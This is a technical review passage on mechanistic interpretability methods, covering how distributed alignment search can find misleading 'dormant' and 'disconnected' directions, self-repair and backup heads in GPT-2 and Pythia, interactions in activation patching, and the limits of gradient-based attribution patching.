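The first neuron is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output if it were nonzero but is 0 on every input. Only the third carries the input to the output. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives the following results.

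| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (h1 + h2)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (h1 − h2)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching h1 or h2 alone has no effect, but patching their sum works as well as patching h3. The two runs differ along the combined direction because h1 differs, and to remove that difference the patch has to move h1 and h2 by equal amounts. This sets h2 to 2, a value no input produces, and the change in h2 changes the output.

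Patching along h3 also produces an unnatural activation, (1, 0, 5), since h1 and h3 are equal on every input. But that patch changes the output through the connection the network normally uses, so the divergence is harmless.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern on the IOI task. In this task, the S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in this MLP that would change the signal, and another in the residual stream just after it.

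The effect of a patch is the percentage fall in the logit difference. At 100%, the right and wrong names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name's logit is higher.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Runs that gave the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
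| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP made the network slightly more confident in the right name, while patching one direction in the MLP's activations removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction. The effect of patching the direction in the residual stream did not depend on a disconnected part. That direction was also similar to the one that most affects the name movers' attention (cosine similarity 0.78).

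Such directions are easy to find in MLPs. The 3,072 neurons affect the rest of the network only through a matrix that turns them into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. The disconnected part comes from these dimensions, along which the neurons still vary with the order of the names because the MLP's input contains this information. The dormant part exists because some combination of neurons can write nearly any vector into the residual stream, including the one that redirects the name movers.

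This argument does not depend on the MLP's training. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect to find such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They had tested the original direction on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular prompts does not explain its effect.

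They report the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where patching one direction of an MLP could make the network output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. They also showed that, in layers 20 to 35, the weight edits of Meng and colleagues are nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction. That intervention stops working when the direction's disconnected part is removed. This may be why an edit can succeed in a layer that did not supply the original fact.

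### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects are facts about how the network represents information and may be evidence of latent causal structure. Activations vary along many directions, including some that later weights partly ignore, and Wu and colleagues see no reason to expect a useful direction to be orthogonal to all of those.

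Their main technical argument concerns the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. They apply it to h3, which everyone agrees is the right direction in the three-neuron network. The output depends only on 2·h2 + h3, so lowering h2 by 1 and raising h3 by 2 does not change the output. Part of h3 lies along this inert direction. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the right direction.

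The 20% figure assumes that the vector stays at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch on the whole line that a vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length one, and then h3 keeps its full effect. But the misleading direction, (h1 + h2)/√2, also passes the rescaled test, because what remains of it lies on the same line. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, compared with 20% for h3. Neither version of the test singles out the right direction in this network, because the output is a single number and so only one line in the space of activations affects it. GPT-2's MLP writes 768 numbers, so the test is more informative there.

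Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2's MLP made the network choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything, because they often see accuracies around 85% in their own work. They add that the logit difference can fall by half while behaviour hardly changes, as when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the logit difference by 46.7% lowers those odds to about 6.5 to 1. This is a large effect for one component among several that influence the choice.

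Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and any direction that makes the network give the source's answer would succeed, even if it had nothing to do with how the network recalls facts in general.

The two sides disagree mostly about what to call the result for the MLP in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream but only 4% in the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Atticus Geiger, first author on the DAS paper, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original critique, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

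Makelov and colleagues also discuss a reading of their result that is closer to that of Wu and colleagues, in which the MLP may contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other. A patch along one of them would stop the cancellation. In the three-neuron network, these directions would be the last two rows of the table, which change the output by 4 and −4. Makelov and colleagues think this reading is unlikely for GPT-2, because it would have to hold for every MLP between communicating components, even one with random weights. The case of random weights seems decisive, since training cannot have given them a role in the task.

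### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the three-neuron network, patching everything at once changes the output by 4. Patching h3, (h1 + h2)/√2 and (h1 − h2)/√2 one at a time changes it by 4, 4 and −4, which sum to 4. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that in any network, the separate changes sum approximately to the total change.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and w the gradient of the output, which gives its response to a small change in each entry of the activation. To first order, which means treating the output as a straight-line function of the activation, patching along a unit direction d changes the output by

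(w·d)(d·Δ)

If the directions d1, d2, … are at right angles to each other and span the whole space, these effects sum to w·Δ, the effect of patching the entire activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the entire activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole patch has an effect of 1. A patch along (0.92, 0.38), which lies halfway between Δ and w, has an effect of 1.21, and a patch at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21. The halfway patch moves the activation by 0.35 along the second coordinate, where the two inputs do not differ, and the patch at right angles reverses that movement. If w is instead (0, 1), the whole patch has no effect, but a patch along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 0.5. The difference between the inputs is then disconnected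 and the direction that affects the output is dormant, as in Makelov and colleagues' example.

If the angle between Δ and w is θ, the halfway direction has the largest effect of all, and its ratio to the effect of the whole patch is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

For the two-neuron network, θ is 25 degrees and the ratio is 1.05, which is why (0.84, 0.54) had a larger effect than the correct direction. For the three-neuron network, θ is about 72 degrees and the ratio is 2.08. A search that rewards a larger output would choose a direction with twice the effect of either h3 or the direction that Makelov and colleagues warn about.

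### What the training objective contributes

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much the effect of a DAS patch exceeds that of patching the whole vector in language models. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes a short review such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the patched values come from a negative review. The total effect T is the change in the logit difference between "terrible" and "great" when the whole review is replaced. After the last layer, patching the entire running vector at the final position gives exactly T. Patching one direction found by DAS gave 3.0 T.

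The usual training loss for DAS, cross-entropy, reaches zero only when the network assigns probability 1 to the source's answer. The network assigns a lower probability even when it processes the actual source, so a larger effect still lowers the loss after the patch has reached T. To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS from the same starting directions with a different loss, the squared distance from T.

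The two losses were compared on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, the median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T across models. With squared error, the effect of DAS differed from T by a median of 3.0%. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the mean difference and the direction that affects the output was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 T. This maximum could be predicted closely before any training.

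In earlier layers, patching the entire running vector at one position no longer gives T, because other positions also carry information, so the effect of the whole patch has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at 18,221 places in six small models, and DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole patch at 16,489 of them. For example, at the verb of the film review in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the whole patch had an effect of 0.09 T and the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86 T. When they held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the effect of DAS fell to 0.09 T, so the learned direction had mostly worked by making later positions attend more to the patched one.

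Training with squared error removed most of the excess in these layers too, but only when the target was the measured effect of the whole patch. When the target was T, it produced nearly as much excess as cross-entropy, because a single position normally contributes only part of T. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although the whole patch had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of the DAS effects at these places were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

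On CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by how strongly their patches change the output, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as the whole patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to the loss DAS is trained on, although it had seemed to show that DAS isolates concepts better. Even the direction in GPT-2's residual stream that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than the whole patch, 140.7% against 123.6%. It may still be the right direction, but one should not attribute all of its effect to the network.

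Patching the whole activation measures only a net effect, which limits its use as a reference. Suppose two parts of an activation oppose each other in ordinary runs, like the components P and Q that contribute 3 and −3 to a logit difference. Patching either part alone then has a larger effect than patching the whole, even if both patches use only pathways the network normally uses. A larger effect from a part is therefore a reason to investigate how the patch works, but it doesn't prove that a hidden pathway is responsible.

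### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen built their hidden pathways into GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, and could switch the pathways off to see which results changed. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The two tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

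Each added unit measures how far a later activation x extends along a direction u:

unit = max(0, u·x − b)

Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the experiment. The unit is therefore zero on all of these prompts and the network behaves as before, but an intervention can push u·x over the threshold. In one version, the units affect the output directly. In two others, they drive one existing neuron or 64, which can push those neurons outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these three versions unit-visible, because at least one unit or neuron takes a value it never takes on a natural prompt. In the remaining version, the signal is spread over 128 neurons and limited so that each stays within its natural range and only the combination of their values is unnatural.

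They next trained DAS on the altered networks and counted a success as relying on the pathway if the added units supplied more than half of the final logit difference. For unit-visible pathways, the shares were:

| Model | Pronoun task | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

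DAS does not always select a hidden pathway. In GPT-2, it mostly used the natural mechanism for choosing between "is" and "are". Liu and Chen attribute this to a strong natural signal. DAS also relied on the in-range pathways much less often, in 6% to 25% of its successes on the pronoun task. But Liu and Chen had made the unit-visible pathways powerful. Exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation changed the logit difference by about 3, nearly as much as GPT-2's entire logit difference on the IOI task. The experiment therefore shows what a search does when an easy shortcut exists, but not how often training creates one.

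### Testing for the wrong mechanism

The distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance on the pronoun task, so Liu and Chen relied on the test from the previous section, which repeats an intervention while holding later MLP neurons within their natural ranges. Each range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end, and each layer receives the corrected output of the one before. The score is

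(logit difference lost when neurons are held in range) / (typical natural logit difference)

with the logit difference measured in favour of the answer that the intervention produced. If the score is above 1, activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than the network's usual margin between the answers. A change that later layers ignore gets a score of zero, however far it moves the activation. In a small artificial network, distance measures set to catch 90% of the harmful cases also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones. The new test flagged none of the harmless ones.

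In the language models, the test scored high, 0.82 to 1.00, at detecting unit-visible pathways. These are easy to detect because holding neurons in range more or less switches the pathways off. The test scored low on in-range pathways, 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

Liu and Chen tried to detect unnatural combinations by first moving each later layer's activation towards the 30 most similar natural ones. This raised the scores for in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen2.5-7B. On the pronoun task, the scores were still only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2. No method they tried was reliable in every model.

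### How common is the problem?

Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of the standard methods' successes in the original models scored above 1, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B. By comparison, 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on unit-visible pathways had scored above 1, so such successes are probably rare on the tasks they studied.

In-range pathways could be much more common. In the altered models, the test caught at most 2.6% of in-range cases, and it caught none in half of the combinations of model and task. Even at the 2.6% rate, it would flag only 0.8% of all successes if nearly a third of them used in-range pathways.

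Liu and Chen also trained DAS while excluding the direction it had found before and the direction along which activations vary most. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the 154 successes of this restricted search on the "is" or "are" task had suspicious scores, above 1. All 49 came from patches at the final position, where patching the whole activation produced no such scores. They may be natural examples of a hidden pathway, although holding neurons in range can exaggerate the effect if later layers compensate. In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, none of 2,232 successes failed the test when Liu and Chen excluded only one direction of variation, which suggests that the real signal extends over several directions. A second working direction is therefore not necessarily a shortcut.

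These low figures can be reconciled with those of Tanyel and Ayvaz, who found an excess at about nine places in ten, because the two papers measure different things. A patch can have too large an effect while every later neuron stays within its natural range, and after the last layer there are no later neurons to check. Even in earlier layers, much of the excess came from changes in attention, and holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess. Liu and Chen test only MLP neurons at the final position, so their test could miss an attention head that starts attending to a word it normally gives little weight.

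Together, the two papers suggest that DAS often overstates how much a site contributes, but there is little evidence so far that it often works through normally inactive neurons. The evidence is thinnest for unnatural combinations and for attention, and it comes mostly from short, simple prompts. Liu and Chen's largest model has 7 billion parameters, and the six models that Tanyel and Ayvaz examined throughout have at most about 1 billion, so the results may not carry over to today's much larger models.

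Some researchers already guard against overstated effects. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports the effect of a learned subspace only as the margin above two controls, one of which is a random subspace. It also tests whether the subspace works for types of text not used in training. The random subspace is a weak control for this purpose because nobody has optimised it. Running the same search on a network with random weights would better show what optimisation alone can achieve. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site, which takes little extra computation. This would be especially useful for studies such as *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which trains DAS with cross-entropy and treats a larger change in the odds as evidence of greater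 causal efficacy.

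## Self-repair, redundant causes and interactions

Comparing a learned direction with the whole activation can reveal overestimated effects. Testing single components can also underestimate effects. Suppose components A and B are both 1, and the output is y = max(A, B). Setting either component to 0 alone leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers y to 0. All three measurements are exact, yet a researcher who ablated only one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

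### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes and each would have been enough to produce it. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have broken it. According to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so its breaking depends on neither. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that researchers face the same problem when they ablate components one at a time.

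If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Billy's has no effect, though it would have broken the bottle had Suzy missed. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller regards backup heads in language models as a case of it. Such backups are relatively easy to find, because researchers can ablate the components they already know about and see which others become important. Overdetermination, in which both rocks hit at once and either would have broken the bottle, is harder to detect because removing either cause alone changes nothing. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components do the same job, their effects usually add up, so removing one of them has at least some effect.

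Mueller also warns that if B depends causally on A, and C on B, C need not depend on A. Suppose a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked. They would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a component can have no effect on the output even though it affects a later component that does. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, included a feature that promotes the next number but did not explain what activates it. Mueller found the missing steps by measuring effects on this feature instead of the output. Earlier features that respond to particular numbers feed into others that respond to increasing sequences.

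### Evidence of self-repair

Self-repair occurs when later components make up for an ablated one. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, where disabling all three name mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had made the network robust to missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout.

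They ran 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures of each layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenter ablates the layer by resampling its output and lets later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because the ablation also deprives later layers of information. In the examples they examined closely, one later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, while late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, such responses offset about 70% of the loss.

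An attention layer that contributes more and an MLP that subtracts less can hide an ablation equally well, but the ablated component plays a different role in each case. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with y = x + f, where x is the component and normally equals the input u. If f = −x, a later component cancels whatever x contributes, so y is always 0. If f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is missing, a backup replaces x, so y is always u. Setting x to 0 doesn't change y in either network. In ordinary runs, however, x has no net effect on the output under cancellation, but supplies all of it when there is a backup.

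Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the evidence to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In several families of models, many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, though it was usually incomplete. For the same head, self-repair could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction.

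### Rescaling the running vector

Some self-repair happens without any head or MLP responding to the ablation. As in Drori's experiments on sparse models, ablation tends to shorten the final running vector. Normalisation then divides the vector by a smaller number, which increases the contributions of all the other components.

For example, suppose the running vector is (4, 3). The network divides it by its length, 5, and the first coordinate of the result, 0.8, is the correct token's logit. One head contributed (1, 3) to the vector, so its direct effect on the logit is 1/5 = 0.2. Removing the head leaves (3, 0). Dividing this by the old length, 5, would lower the logit to 0.6, but the new length is 3, so the logit rises to 1 even though the head's direct effect was positive.

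Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head that has only the final normalisation after it. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect with the old divisor, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔD

In the example, this is (2/3) · 0.8 − (5/3) · 0.2 = 0.2. Much smaller changes in the divisor can also matter. If the logit is 10 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term alone adds 0.2.

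They found a real case in Pythia-160M, where attention and MLPs work in parallel within each layer, so only the normalisation follows the last layer's heads. Zero-ablating one of these heads raised the correct token's logit on some tokens, even though the head's direct effect on them was positive. Among the 2% of tokens on which another head in that layer contributed most, the normalisation's divisor shrank on 91% under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They therefore suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

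They estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but call this a rough indication. They had to cap the share for each token between 0 and 100%, because the uncapped values were too extreme to average meaningfully. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, so it is best not to rely much on the exact number.

### A real backup or a by-product?

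Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but came to suspect that much of it is a by-product of ablation. One reason to doubt the intentional explanation is that ordinary use never removes a head, so a backup for that event seems a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would make backups useful at that stage, but nobody has confirmed this.

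Cancellation also explains some of what looks like repair. Suppose a component adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that component, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3x. This is self-repair of 0.7x by Rushing and Nanda's definition. But the component's net contribution in ordinary runs is also 0.3x, so the ablation measures it correctly and the direct effect, x, overstates it. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons of this kind often accounted for much of the repair in the last MLP, though the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

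In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gradually moved these neurons' activations towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, instead of deleting them. They then measured how much other units contributed to the verdict.

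A backup that switches on only when the main signal disappears should contribute nothing extra until some threshold. What they found was closer to a straight line,

contribution = c + γλ

where λ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 halfway and −1 when the main neurons have the values from the opposite statement. Of 81 units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, which means that the unit contributes more as the main signal weakens. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well, with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

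Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in their true-or-false experiment. This figure may be so far below Rushing and Nanda's because the swap uses natural values and does not necessarily shorten the running vector. The experiment covers one task, and the researchers chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Still, it is good evidence that these units respond in proportion to the signal rather than only when it fails.

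The best evidence for real backups comes from Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their IOI prompts, disabling the three name movers lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then disabled the name movers again but held the backup heads at their outputs from the ordinary run. This cost a further 0.57 of the logit difference, so the repair really does depend on these heads responding. Nor was it mostly rescaling: with the divisors fixed, the heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effects. (Such responses can also distort tests that hold later neurons within their natural ranges.)

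These results are compatible with a linear response, since a head whose contribution grows steadily as the name movers' contribution shrinks has a negative slope. They fit less well with the claim that ablation only reduces other heads' opposition to the right name, because the backup heads' combined contribution already favoured that name in ordinary runs and favoured it more after ablation.

Rushing and Nanda suggest why a network might have backup heads even if it doesn't need protection against damage. The backup heads also copy names on other kinds of text, and they began copying names on the IOI task when they were given the running vector that the name movers normally receive. Perhaps many heads can copy names, the earliest one to detect that a name is needed copies it, and its output keeps later heads from doing the same. Removing that head would then cause the next one to copy the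 name, even though this backup didn't develop to protect against damage. This explanation can't apply to every head, because Rushing and Nanda note that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to get repaired.

### How much comes from each source

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each of three causes contributed to self-repair on the IOI task. They calculated the total repair by subtracting the measured fall in the logit difference from the direct contribution of the ablated heads. When they ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97. Of this, 0.51 came from a net increase in the contributions of other heads and MLPs, 0.32 from reduced suppression by heads that normally suppress the predicted name, and about 0.14 from rescaling.

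The amount of repair depended strongly on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at a point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55, so its logit difference ended slightly higher than before ablation, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. This is partly because heads in the smaller model suppressed the correct name much more in ordinary runs (by 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the larger model), so there was more suppression for ablation to reduce. They found the same trend in a second family of models. If the trend continues at larger sizes, self-repair may be a smaller problem in today's much larger models than in GPT-2 small, but the experiment covers only one task.

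Gupta and colleagues also found repair after a more realistic kind of damage. When they stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. They made the rounding deliberately crude, so these numbers don't apply to carefully compressed models. The result does show that compensation can occur without setting a head's output to zero.

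### Interactions in patching estimates

Self-repair is one way in which a component's effect can depend on the state of the others. Statisticians call any such dependence an interaction. In activation patching, it appears as the gap between the two directions of the experiment:

interaction = effect of inserting the corrupted value into the clean run − effect of restoring the clean value in the corrupted run

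In the earlier OR example, where either component is enough, the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. It is 1 − 0 = 1 in the AND example, and 0 when the output is the average of A and B.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that the usual practice of inserting corrupted values measures the restoring effect plus the interaction. They call the restoring effect "pure", though it also depends on a background, in this case the corrupted run.

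They also show what makes the interaction large. Take y = A · B, and let A and B differ between the two runs by δA and δB. The interaction is then δA · δB, so doubling both differences quadruples it. For a network they prove the bound

|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · K

Here δM is the change in the patched component's output, δB is now the change in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component, and K is the maximum curvature of the later computation between the states involved. If the later layers act linearly, K is 0 and there is no interaction at any distance. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted values, the interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

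The second prompt therefore affects how closely the two directions of patching agree. When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, both directions ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On IOI, the correlation was 0.92 when the second prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it contained three different names (0.15 in GPT-2 medium).

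Name mover head 9.9 shows how much this can change a single result. When the corrupted prompt contained three different names, restoring the head's clean value raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. Inserting its corrupted value into the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect. For the heads that detect the repeated name, inserting corrupted values had a larger effect than restoring clean ones. Restoring them did almost nothing, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name and the rest of the network did not use their output.

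The experiments also suggest that the label "backup head" may not fit every head it is given to. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each head's effect changed when they also patched the name movers. The effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the task to helping. But three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were patched. The repair that Gong and colleagues measured for the group of eight may therefore come mainly from the other heads in the group.

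Larger groups of heads also interact, in ways that a list of single-head effects would not reveal. Patching the 26 heads of the IOI circuit with corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads are useful while the circuit is intact, since patching them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is patched, they push the output toward the wrong name, so patching them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

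### Gates and missing connections

Chen and colleagues describe interactions inside circuits using AND, OR and adder gates. In an adder gate, each connection contributes separately. Their account explains why a search can return an incomplete circuit that scores perfectly. To reproduce the output, a circuit needs every connection into an AND or adder gate, but only one into each OR gate, so a search that rewards small circuits will drop the other connections into the OR gates. If removing the circuit is to destroy the behaviour, the circuit must include every connection into the OR and adder gates, but only one into each AND gate.

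Which OR connection survives can depend on the order of the search or its random starting point. In their tests on GPT-2 small, circuits from repeated searches differed less when the search also restored clean values. In the IOI circuits they inspected, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates represent redundancy. However, real activations are not simply on or off, and the classification of gates depends on how many connections each search keeps.

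Single patches also leave some interactions undetermined in principle. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider two components that each have one number as output, a and b, where b = m·a + c unless someone intervenes. Patching the earlier component lets b follow along this line. Patching the later one leaves a at its ordinary value, a0. The term

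(a − a0)(b − m·a − c)

is zero in all of these runs, so a researcher could add any multiple of it to an explanation without contradicting the data. If the output can be any cubic polynomial in a and b, it has 10 coefficients, and single patches determine only 7 combinations of them. With five components, they determine 16 out of 56.

Such interactions can be small. Kadu and colleagues tested one in the IOI circuit by patching a name mover head together with an earlier S-inhibition head that influences it. When they changed the S-inhibition head while holding the name mover's output fixed, the name mover's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its usual magnitude in the median run. This suggests that the S-inhibition head affects what the name mover writes much more than how later layers use it.

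### The number of possible experiments

Ruling out every interaction among n components would require ablating all 2^n subsets of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives about 2 × 10^43 subsets. Testing them all at a billion runs per second would take more than 10^26 years, even with only one replacement value per head and one prompt. Testing all pairs of heads requires 10,296 runs and all triples 487,344, but neither would reveal a function that four heads can each perform alone.

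Even single patches become expensive when the units are small. The MLPs of GPT-2 small contain 36,864 neurons, so patching each one at a single position takes 36,864 runs per pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attribution patching as a fast approximation. It estimates the effect of replacing an activation a with a′ as

g · (a′ − a)

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to a. Two ordinary runs supply a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, supplies all the gradients. The cost therefore hardly depends on how many components one wants to test.

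The estimate treats the network as a linear function of the activation. If y = a², changing a from 1 to 0 lowers y by 1, but the gradient predicts a fall of 2. When components are redundant, the estimate can miss an effect entirely. Let y = min(1, A + B) with A = B = 1. A small change in either component leaves y at 1, so both gradients are zero. The estimated effect of removing both components is therefore zero, but the real effect is 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient methods that only insert corrupted values find none of the connections into an OR gate. A search that removes connections one after another finds one, because B becomes necessary once A is gone.

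Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, show that the error of a gradient approximation can grow with the distance an activation is moved. They moved an activation from its value on a clean prompt towards its value on a prompt with damaged words. The gradient predicted the change in the logit well when the activation had moved a quarter of the way. After the full replacement, the errors were about eight times as large on prompts where the damage led to a wrong answer as on prompts where the model still answered correctly. They damaged inputs rather than ablating components, but the approximation is the same.

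Exact measurements don't necessarily find backups better than gradients do. Gong and colleagues tested how often methods ranked a known IOI backup head above another head, where chance is 0.5. Ablating each head in the intact network scored 0.60, slightly worse than gradient-based attribution patching at 0.65. A refined version of attribution patching scored 0.67. Their own method ablates each head twice, once with the name movers intact and once with them disabled, to find heads whose effect grows. It scored 0.94, and so did a gradient version of the same comparison. For this task, measuring only in the intact network hurt accuracy more than using gradients did.

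Their method needs about two runs per head on each batch of prompts, or 284 in total for this circuit, and it captures interactions of every order between a head and the disabled group. It worked less well on a wider set of tests covering four kinds of mechanism, where its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head carried. The researcher must also know which components to disable first. In y = max(A, B), the method finds B if the researcher already suspects A, but otherwise it finds neither.

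## What exact effects do not establish

Even if a researcher ran every possible combination of ablations on a network and recorded each effect exactly, the resulting table would list effects for heads and neurons, but not for refusal, honesty or grammatical number, which are the things people usually ask about. Someone would still have to decide which activations, if any, amount to a concept, whereas researchers running a drug trial define the treatment and outcome before the study begins.

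### From neurons to concepts

A causal claim can be literally accurate but still misleading if its variable is poorly chosen. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

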